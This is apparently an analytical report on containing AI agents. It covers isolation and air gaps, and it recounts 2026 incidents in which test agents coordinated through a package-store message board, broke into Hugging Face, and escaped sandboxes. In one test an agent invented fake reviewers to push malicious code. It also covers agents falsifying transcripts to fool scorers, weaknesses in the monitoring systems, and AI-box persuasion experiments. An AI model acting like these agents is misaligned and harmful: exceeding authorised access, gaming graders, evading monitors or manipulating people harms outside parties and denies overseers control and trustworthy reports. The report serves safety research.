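The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues also recommend keeping an AI from learning about psychology, cybersecurity and the machines it runs on, since this knowledge could help it escape. Developers have almost entirely ignored this recommendation and train their models on vast amounts of public text, which covers all three subjects. An AI without this knowledge would be easier to contain, but it would be poor at programming and even worse at security testing. Babcock and colleagues noted a related conflict with safety research,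 because an AI that learns what people value also learns how to manipulate them.

The guidelines also sort containment measures by the burden they impose. Light containment, such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, is about as much trouble as using a software library. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware or independent supervision, adds noticeable costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment makes the system far less useful, for example by restricting the AI to answering a few yes-or-no questions or by putting its data centre somewhere almost inaccessible.

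Babcock and colleagues expected competing developers to reject heavy containment because it would put them behind, and so far they seem to have been right. The measures OpenAI described in 2024 were mostly light. A break-in at another company led OpenAI to adopt heavier monitoring, which fits the medium category because it uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run.

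The guidelines also predicted that clusters would be hard to isolate. Developers built most sandboxing tools for a single machine. GPUs make isolation harder because the software that controls them is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) notes that supercomputers have strongly influenced the design of AI data centres. Supercomputers get their speed by letting processors exchange data quickly, so isolating the processors from one another makes the system slower.

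### Why isolated environments keep connections

OpenAI described its July tests as "highly isolated". They allowed one network connection, to an internal store of software packages, and the store fetched new packages from outside. Packages are ready-made pieces of software that save programmers from writing everything themselves, and an agent often cannot run a program without the packages it depends on.

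A company could copy a fixed set of packages into the cluster and cut the connection. That works for a test whose required packages are known, but AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need for a complex task. If somebody takes one working day to approve each new package, and researchers discover ten missing packages one after another, they will lose two weeks and probably start asking for exceptions.

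Logging connections carry records of the system's behaviour to the people and programs that check for problems. Cutting them closes a possible way out, but an investigator would then have to enter the cluster to find out what the agent had done. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not be able to handle the amount of data in AI systems. It adds that stopping machines to deal with an attack means losing expensive computing time.

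Authentication connections let the cluster check who is logging in. OpenAI's 2024 clusters used a Microsoft identity service that could also flag unusual logins. A separate identity system inside the cluster would remove that connection, but administrators would have to run two systems and remember to close a departing employee's account in both. Companies can leave the connection in place and reduce the risk by keeping passwords and login tokens away from the agent. A University of Cambridge guide for software developers describes a sandbox that does this by storing the agent's login token on the host.

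Metrics are measurements such as temperature, power use and the progress of a training run. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) says that data-centre operators often air-gap the controls for the building's equipment and then cross the gap for reporting, management or maintenance. Without such connections, staff have to check the equipment in person, and a fault could waste hours of computing on thousands of chips before anyone noticed.

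Research clusters also change constantly. OpenAI's automatic tools checked the configuration of its clusters after every change, usually several times a day. On an isolated cluster, somebody would have to bring in changes one at a time, or save them up and work with an outdated system. OpenAI also wrote that it was sometimes "vital" to allow exceptions for research, with other controls to compensate. Each exception may be sensible, but together they can leave a cluster much less isolated than its designers intended.

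OpenAI's response to the July incident suggests that isolation can be expensive and slow down work. The company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before restarting it. By 18 August, many training runs and tests of its upcoming Astra model were still on hold until they met the new standards. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. It was also expanding its monitoring and asking for stronger evidence that its models would behave as intended, so isolation was not the only cause of the delay.

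### What an air gap does and does not settle

A company could avoid many of these problems by disconnecting the cluster from all outside networks. This air gap would stop outsiders from attacking the cluster over the internet, and an agent that broke out of its sandbox would have no outside machine to contact. In July, OpenAI's package store had internet access. If staff had filled the store by hand and given it no outside connection, the agents could not have got online by taking control of it. They could still have used it to exchange messages, because an air gap around a cluster doesn't separate the agents inside.

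The cluster would still need data and software from outside. Researchers would bring in training data and take out results. Administrators would have to install updates, since old software contains faults that attackers already know about, but every update would bring in code written by outsiders. Staff could inspect the code first, though they couldn't realistically understand every line.

OpenAI argued in 2024 that nearly all of the social benefit of weights comes from using them online. This argument is much weaker for research than for products. A public chatbot needs an internet connection, but training only requires that the weights be on working machines that researchers can use, and those machines could be behind an air gap.

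One compromise is a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A cluster could use one to send out its logs without letting anything back in through the same device. Waterfall Security's *Advice for isolating vital systems* quotes CI Fortify, guidance for operators of essential industrial equipment. The guidance ranks physical isolation as the most effective protection but says it will probably force staff to do some work by hand. It ranks data diodes next because they let some data keep moving. A cluster that also has to receive updates would need a route in each direction, and the two routes together would amount to a two-way connection, although a slower one that is easier to inspect.

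People can undo the isolation without meaning any harm. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems, so a strict air gap that makes ordinary work very frustrating could be less secure than a guarded connection that people are willing to use. Electronic equipment also gives off signals even when its cables are removed. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified sites, data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against these emissions.

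Attackers can cross an air gap too. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes access to air-gapped networks among the kinds of attack that the most secure AI facilities should plan for.

An air gap makes transfers across it slower and easier to count. A software package repository can answer thousands of requests an hour without anyone checking them, while a technician carrying drives might make five trips a day, and a guard can inspect every drive. Much of that advantage disappears if the research requires fifty trips a day and the guard starts letting people through without inspecting their drives.

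## Where isolation failed in 2026 and how it was rebuilt

OpenAI's research clusters relied on a guarded connection, the internal package store, rather than an air gap. By mid-July 2026, agents had used the store to contact one another, reach the internet and break into another company. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this and let the tests continue.

### Two warnings and a restart

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that its environment did not contain. It left a note in the package store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched packages from that store. Others soon found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet, which was forbidden. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw both the notes and the internet access at about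 that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff to agents probing the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also recognised that agents were using the package store to leave each other messages. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test, presumably because an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss when a hacking test sets it off.

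The agents' traffic overloaded the store on 4 July and brought it down. The next day, responders looking into the outage found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders took it offline, withdrew the agents' passwords and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. They also reported a flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the store's software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

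OpenAI later wrote that the leaders handling the July response had not understood why the message board mattered. Yet an internal team had seen it in May, and the June responders had also identified it. The most likely explanation is that the information stayed with the people who found it. The July team therefore treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server.

Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. They got out through a shared internal service that had an outside connection, so blocking direct internet access from the sandboxes had not been enough.

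### From the message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI brought in outside researchers to work out what the agents had done next. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them used a new message board between 8 and 13 July. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

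On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted 14 of them on the board. By 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, which serve its customers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one program to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The intrusion lasted until 13 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other internal data. They had also used someone's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and broken into an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service. Modal said its own platform had not been compromised.

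The agents did all this while trying to pass a test. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

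Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not trust this shortcut, because they had read the public description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer also checked how an agent had obtained its flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for ready-made solutions. The attack was pointless by both accounts, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check and would have accepted a calculated flag.

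The estimates of how many agents took part are more reliable than the explanation of their motives. Wijk and colleagues had nearly all the messages from the main board, but for motives they relied on the reasoning agents wrote in about 1,300 long transcripts. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders influenced some of their editing decisions.

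The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. Agents had tried to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different kinds of log, but an investigator would still want to know which logs an agent could alter before relying on any.

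### Eleven days to notice

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package store. The cause was separate activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that day. Some of them, running on a different internal model, had picked up material left by earlier runs. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests and searching the files that agents had stored outside the company.

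Those files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own systems were broken into. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet, and it was not about Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might well have learned of the attack from its victim, which already had the address.

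OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring that reads its agents' written reasoning. The company says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But recognising a known attack is easier than catching a new one, which may look different.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products. Hugging Face suffered real damage, but it was limited considering how much access the agents had. The agents were looking for information about a test, and an attacker with the same access who wanted to destroy or sell something could have done far more harm.

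### Environments left open by mistake

In some other tests that year, the agents did not have to break through anything. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the environment open to the real internet. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 created ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google had similar cases, which involved the security-testing contractor Irregular.

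A model in this position has been asked to attack a set of targets and told that none of them is real. It may miss signs that they are real, and a more careful model might stop to check, but it is mostly following its instructions. The people running the test relied on a network boundary that did not exist, so the outcome shows very little about whether the model could have gotten past a working one.

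The agents at OpenAI had better reason to know they were going too far. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then set that concern aside because it was still looking for a solution. A second agent paused over similar doubts, and another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. A company can catch an open environment by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test, which takes minutes. That check would have helped OpenAI much less, because its sandboxes had no direct internet access. Both kinds of failure do the same harm to the people whose servers an agent breaks into, whether or not the agent thought the servers were real.

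### The first repairs and the September breach

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research sandboxes off from the package store. It also required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack and was locking away the model's copies.

OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score, so it can teach a model to cheat if cheating scores well. OpenAI reviewed one training run that had helped produce the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during the run, and that some of this probing had earned rewards.

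The new security rules called for two separate layers of network isolation around risky work, one in the sandbox and the other in the wider cluster. OpenAI also added tripwires and had its own models test the defences.

Agents got out again on 20 September. An internal research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, the search tool gave it no answer and its attempts to reach other search engines failed. It then found a configuration error in a network service and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. To check that the connection worked, it asked for the capital of France. The chatbot answered "Paris", and the agent then sent more questions.

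The monitoring worked well this time, raising an alarm within about 15 minutes, which a staff member acknowledged about three minutes later. OpenAI had planned for the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and ynet reports confusion over whether to stop it at all. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

OpenAI's August rules allowed staff 30 minutes to decide whether to pause the work. In September, detection took 15 minutes, down from eleven days, but the decision took about two and a half hours. An agent can do a great deal in that time. In July, agents went from one program to administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours.

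The barrier had failed. The agent had an innocent reason for using the connection, and asking a chatbot for help with a puzzle harms nobody, but the same connection could have carried other text.

OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. It added two independent blocks and said either one would have prevented the breach. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). It resumed training the other advanced models on 1 October.

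### The offline world

OpenAI described the new arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It now trains its most advanced models, and runs most of its tests on them, without access to the live internet. OpenAI notes that models in development can need tighter limits than customer products because their safety training may not be finished.

A model has to learn how to browse the web before it can do so for customers, so OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. Agents practise searching and reading these pages without ever contacting the live sites. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the agents still have browsers, tools for operating a computer and places to run code, but can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has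 authorised.

If an agent in training has to find last year's opening hours for a museum, a saved page works as well as the live one. But the agent can't book a ticket on a saved page, because there is no server to take the booking. Somebody has to build a convincing imitation of the site, and the agent learns the imitation's quirks along with how to use it. Saved pages also go out of date. These drawbacks seem tolerable for a company that has just had to tell outsiders about its agents' behaviour, but they will grow as customers ask agents to do more than look things up.

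Customers' agents can still use the live web, so a model trained offline may now encounter it for the first time after training. Offline training will not reveal misbehavior that occurs only when real sites respond to the model in unexpected ways. Running later tests online would reveal more of this misbehavior but would bring back some of the original danger.

OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, so the offline world is not an air gap either. To test whether agents could exploit those connections, the company had teams of its best models for cybersecurity attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure. It gave the models source code, configuration details and goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal boundary.

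The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access, according to the OpenAI post quoted by Business Standard. They also escaped from virtual machines and passed messages between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Installing every available update would therefore not have removed the flaw.

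This was a harder test than an ordinary training run. Researchers told the agents to attack and gave them technical information that an agent in training would usually have to discover. ynet reports that in most of the tests of secret communication, they also pointed the agents towards possible channels or supplied a method. The results are therefore better evidence of what determined, well-informed agents can do than of how often an agent will try.

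OpenAI also took some reassurance from the exercise. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That does not rule out harder routes, such as one that a skilled agent would need two days to find, and some training runs last longer than that and involve thousands of agents.

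OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the agents found, reported them to the makers of the affected software and tightened its network rules. It will keep training offline until its safeguards justify more access, but it has not said which improvements would be enough.

### Weaknesses in the monitoring

If nearly every connection can have a flaw, isolation depends heavily on the monitors that watch for agents using those flaws. METR and Redwood Research tested those monitors in a separate pilot project between 21 July and 11 August, and published a summary on 22 October. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff.

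CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.5. At the lower end, about a quarter of these agents' traffic could not be monitored, so an agent would not have needed to hide what it did there.

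The researchers also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitors, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. Another weakness might have let OpenAI's coding agents escape their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do. The researchers demonstrated or worked out these possibilities, but did not report that any agent had exploited them.

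The findings describe serious flaws in the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the project. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood have not verified this, so outsiders have only the company's word for the system's state in October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. Unlike in some earlier work, the researchers could not say on their own authority what OpenAI had removed.

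Anthropic had by then ended live internet access in all its internal tests, a step it announced before OpenAI's October post. ynet describes one of the cases behind the decision, in which Anthropic's model Claude was using a scientific tool on a university's website when the tool returned an error. Claude found a weakness in the site, used it to run commands on the university's server and completed the calculation there. In other cases, the model got around access limits or submitted forms it should not have. Anthropic said the practical effects of the cases it described were minimal, and that in most of them a model met an obstacle and looked for a way around it instead of stopping.

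There were probably many more such episodes than the handful that made the news. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' actions since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. That figure doesn't measure severity, and some cases may be as minor as an unwanted form, but such a long list makes it hard to describe the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

### Ordinary lapses or a warning about capability

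Many critics regard the incidents of 2026 as ordinary security failures at companies that moved too fast. Others see them as a warning about what AI systems can now do, as AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. One of the outside investigators of the July attack took a similar view in an essay for Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

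Critics can cite several failures. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same password for the package store. Its staff saw forbidden internet access in May and the message board in June, yet the tests were running again on 7 July. The machine that agents took over on 19 July had a publicly known flaw. OpenAI's reasoning monitors had concentrated on internal coding agents and did not cover all of its research tests. The September breach and the breaches at Anthropic all began with configuration errors.

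OpenAI's own experiments also support the critics. After the July incident, it measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that accompany its products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the bare research setting. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the products. If it holds up, OpenAI had an effective safeguard available and was not using it. OpenAI had a reason to leave some safeguards off, since the test was meant to measure everything the models could do, but that made it more important to isolate the test securely.

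Mistakes like these are old, and most never lead to an attack on another company because somebody has to find and use the opening. In July the agents did this without a person directing them, and they found flaws that the makers of the package store and Hugging Face did not know about. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents could reach some milestones only by working together, often because one agent risked failing its own task to gather information for the rest. If an equally careless company had used a less capable model, the worst result would probably have been a message board.

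The best evidence on whether the model mattered as well as the environment is a comparison OpenAI did not plan. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of comparable scale both took part in the attack from the same flawed environment, with reduced safeguards. The research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working in groups, carried out the main chain of break-ins, while GPT-5.6 Sol mostly repeated techniques or made limited use of credentials. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published how many agents ran on each model or whether they had the same tasks. But it suggests that the model did matter, and that particular kinds of training mattered more than size. A cleaner experiment would be to run older models in a copy of the July environment and measure how far they got.

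The red-teaming results that OpenAI published in October are the hardest evidence for the critics to explain. OpenAI had already cut back its connections after the July attack, and its agents still found weaknesses in nearly every remaining one. Some were misconfigurations, which the critics can fairly count as more lapses. Others were unknown flaws in software that thousands of companies use, and running such software is not careless. As agents get better at finding these flaws, precautions that used to be sufficient stop being enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent further incidents as agents improve.

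OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", a phrase that deserves some suspicion because it makes one company's failure sound like an industry-wide problem and advertises how powerful the company's models are. The investigators from METR and Redwood had less reason to flatter OpenAI, though they depend on its goodwill for access.

The critics better explain why the July attack went on for so long. Better communication between teams could have stopped it in June, and the failure to do so didn't depend on any advance in AI. The capability reading explains more about what happened after the repairs began. Even after patching everything its agents found, OpenAI has given up live internet access in training, although this hinders its research. It would have had little reason to do that if it thought carelessness was the only problem.

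## The people inside and at the boundary

The OpenAI staff who let the June 2026 test continue could have stopped it, but they misjudged what they saw. No agent had argued with them or tricked them.

Every boundary around an AI system depends on people at some point. Operators read what the system produces and decide what to do with it. Developers know how the system and its defences work, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave the facility. Outsiders may never have heard of the facility but have to decide whether to run its code or believe its messages. Early writers on containment worried mostly about the operators, and in particular that a clever enough machine could talk one of them into letting it out.

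### The AI-box experiment

In Yudkowsky's role-played trials of the AI box, one player acts as a superhuman AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who can release it. They type to each other in private for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by keeping the AI in. In 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in, but both announced that they had let it out.

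Those two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed the AI's part of them voluntarily. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game. The gatekeeper loses only by knowingly releasing the AI, so being tricked into it doesn't count, and neither does accepting the blueprint for a dangerous machine.

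The gatekeeper must keep talking but can refuse for no reason or drop out of character. The AI player controls what happens in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and the gatekeeper cannot reply that the cure killed the patients.

The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from looking at a winning argument and deciding it would never have worked on them.

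He later wrote that he had played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. Other people have repeated the experiment with mixed results. Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage also tightened the rules to stop gatekeepers from typing "k" after every message or browsing the internet during the game. Another player reports a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

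The games are decent evidence against the claim that people can be sure of resisting a boxed AI's persuasion. Yudkowsky played only against people who favoured boxing a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine it persuading them to let it out. If even one of them honestly gave in to a human typing messages, that confidence was misplaced.

These games don't show how often gatekeepers would give in. The players volunteered, and nobody has a complete list of games, so people may have published the surprising results and forgotten the dull ones. The secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. One might have decided that a fictional cure outweighed a fictional danger. Another might have agreed that losing would be good publicity for the risks of AI, an argument that no real AI could use because its release would be real. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

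It is also hard to say which side the game favours. A gatekeeper in the game knows that nothing terrible will follow, but has to listen for two hours and cannot consult a colleague, while a real operator could walk away. A real system, however, would have far more than one evening and could try to persuade everyone it talked to. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading someone to break a rule. If the forty researchers on the imaginary cluster each have five conversations a day, the system would succeed about once a week.

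### Persuasion under controlled conditions

Much better evidence now exists on how persuasive AI is in ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a human or an AI. The software assigned partners at random and did not tell participants which kind they had. Some participants instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, as a baseline.

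The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the most persuasive debaters and canvassers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
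| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

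In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the baseline, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of that partner's claims were false.

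When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring for a locked facility than for politics, because an operator could approve a dangerous transfer before the effect wears off.

These results don't show how well a trained gatekeeper would resist persuasion. The participants were giving opinions that had no consequences for them, nobody had told them to refuse, and moving 13 points on a scale is a much smaller step than breaking a security rule. The study used champion debaters as persuaders, so it didn't measure how well such people resist persuasion. A gatekeeper who knows that the other party is an AI, and has a written rule to say no, should be much harder to persuade. But operators talk to the system every day and rely on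 it for technical work they often can't check themselves.

Any estimate of how often trained gatekeepers give in is mostly guesswork until somebody tests it directly, which would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train people as gatekeepers, pay them a real bonus for refusing one specified request, instruct a model to spend several weeks trying to get them to grant it, and publish the transcripts.

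### A maintainer who refused

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to persuade a real person, but did not ask to be let out. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs, with seven models, in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

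The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. The agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub whose human maintainer decides which changes to accept. It then invented several people to vouch for the code. One claimed to have reviewed it and found nothing harmful, and another thanked the first for the independent review. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

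On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because of "human vigilance". An equally careful but tired maintainer might have accepted the change.

The test had flaws that encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

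On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate reviews of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic also restarted models from a particular point in a transcript to see what they would do next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Every replay started partway through a run, so the 83 per cent does not measure how likely Mythos 5 is to attack somebody in a fresh test. The replays do suggest that the original attack was not a fluke, and that another model in the same position would probably have behaved better.

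AISI's researchers used simulated copies of the original test to examine a possible defence of the agent, that it believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A monitor that accepts "this is only a simulation" as an innocent explanation would therefore miss some of the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

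The two reviews disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives improved training and awareness of being tested as possible reasons. If the second is right, the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged what Mythos 5 did, which is a good reason to keep them on unless a test requires turning them off.

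The maintainer had not agreed to be part of anyone's containment and had no training for it. A facility can write rules for its own operators but cannot impose them on strangers, so it has to stop the messages before they arrive. AISI has moved in that direction. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of tests. AISI was ready to resume most testing by 1 October.

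### Rules for gatekeepers

The most reliable protection against a persuaded gatekeeper is to give no single person the power to release anything. Yudkowsky's rules assumed a gatekeeper with sole authority, but a real facility doesn't need one. An operator who can't open a network connection can't be talked into opening one, but someone can always change the settings, and the system could try to persuade that person instead.

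A two-person rule requires a second approval for important decisions, and Guillotine's vote among seven administrators is a stricter version. The two-person rule works well against one bribed or careless employee, but less well if both people read the same convincing report from the system and neither checks it. People who discussed the box game suggested a useful refinement, in which the second gatekeeper only reads the transcript and the AI doesn't know who that person is, so it can't tailor its argument to them. The two approvers also have to be real and independent, and the agent in AISI's test tried to fake this. Staff badges and hardware login keys make such a fake difficult inside a guarded site, but on the public internet almost anyone can open a second account.

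Two people also can't read everything. In an earlier review of its own cyber tests, Anthropic used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 400 people a year. Companies therefore have to use models to do most of the reading, and a hostile agent may try to influence those models too. In AISI's test, the agent left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. Human approval makes most sense for rare decisions that are hard to reverse, such as adding an outside connection or moving a copy of the weights.

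Banks often make employees take leave because some frauds fail when the fraudster isn't there to maintain them. Rotating operators could similarly expose a private arrangement between an operator and an agent, and it gives the agent less time to learn anyone's weaknesses. But if the agent keeps notes and the new operator doesn't read the old logs, the agent will have a better record of past agreements than the person supervising it. Rotation also increases the number of people who know how the facility works.

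Limiting conversation has the best experimental support, since slower and shorter messages removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. The limit could apply only to requests for permission. An agent could write code at full speed but have to request permission on a short form, with no follow-up argument and a required wait before the answer. This would be much less disruptive than restricting all of the agent's output. The agent could still do harm, because the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a champion debater.

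Vetting through interviews and financial checks can find an employee who owes money or has ties to a foreign government, but it reveals little about whether a loyal engineer will believe a plausible technical excuse. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and a laboratory could run a similar test with rehearsed requests from an agent. It could use the failures to improve its rules instead of punishing people, since punishment might lead them to hide their mistakes.

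The strictest measure is to house staff on site. Los Alamos housed its scientists and their families and censored their mail during the Second World War, yet Klaus Fuchs met his Soviet courier in Santa Fe, a short drive away. Living on site makes secret meetings harder for people less determined than Fuchs. It does nothing to stop the AI system from manipulating staff, and may make manipulation worse, since residents would have fewer outside friends to tell if something seemed odd.

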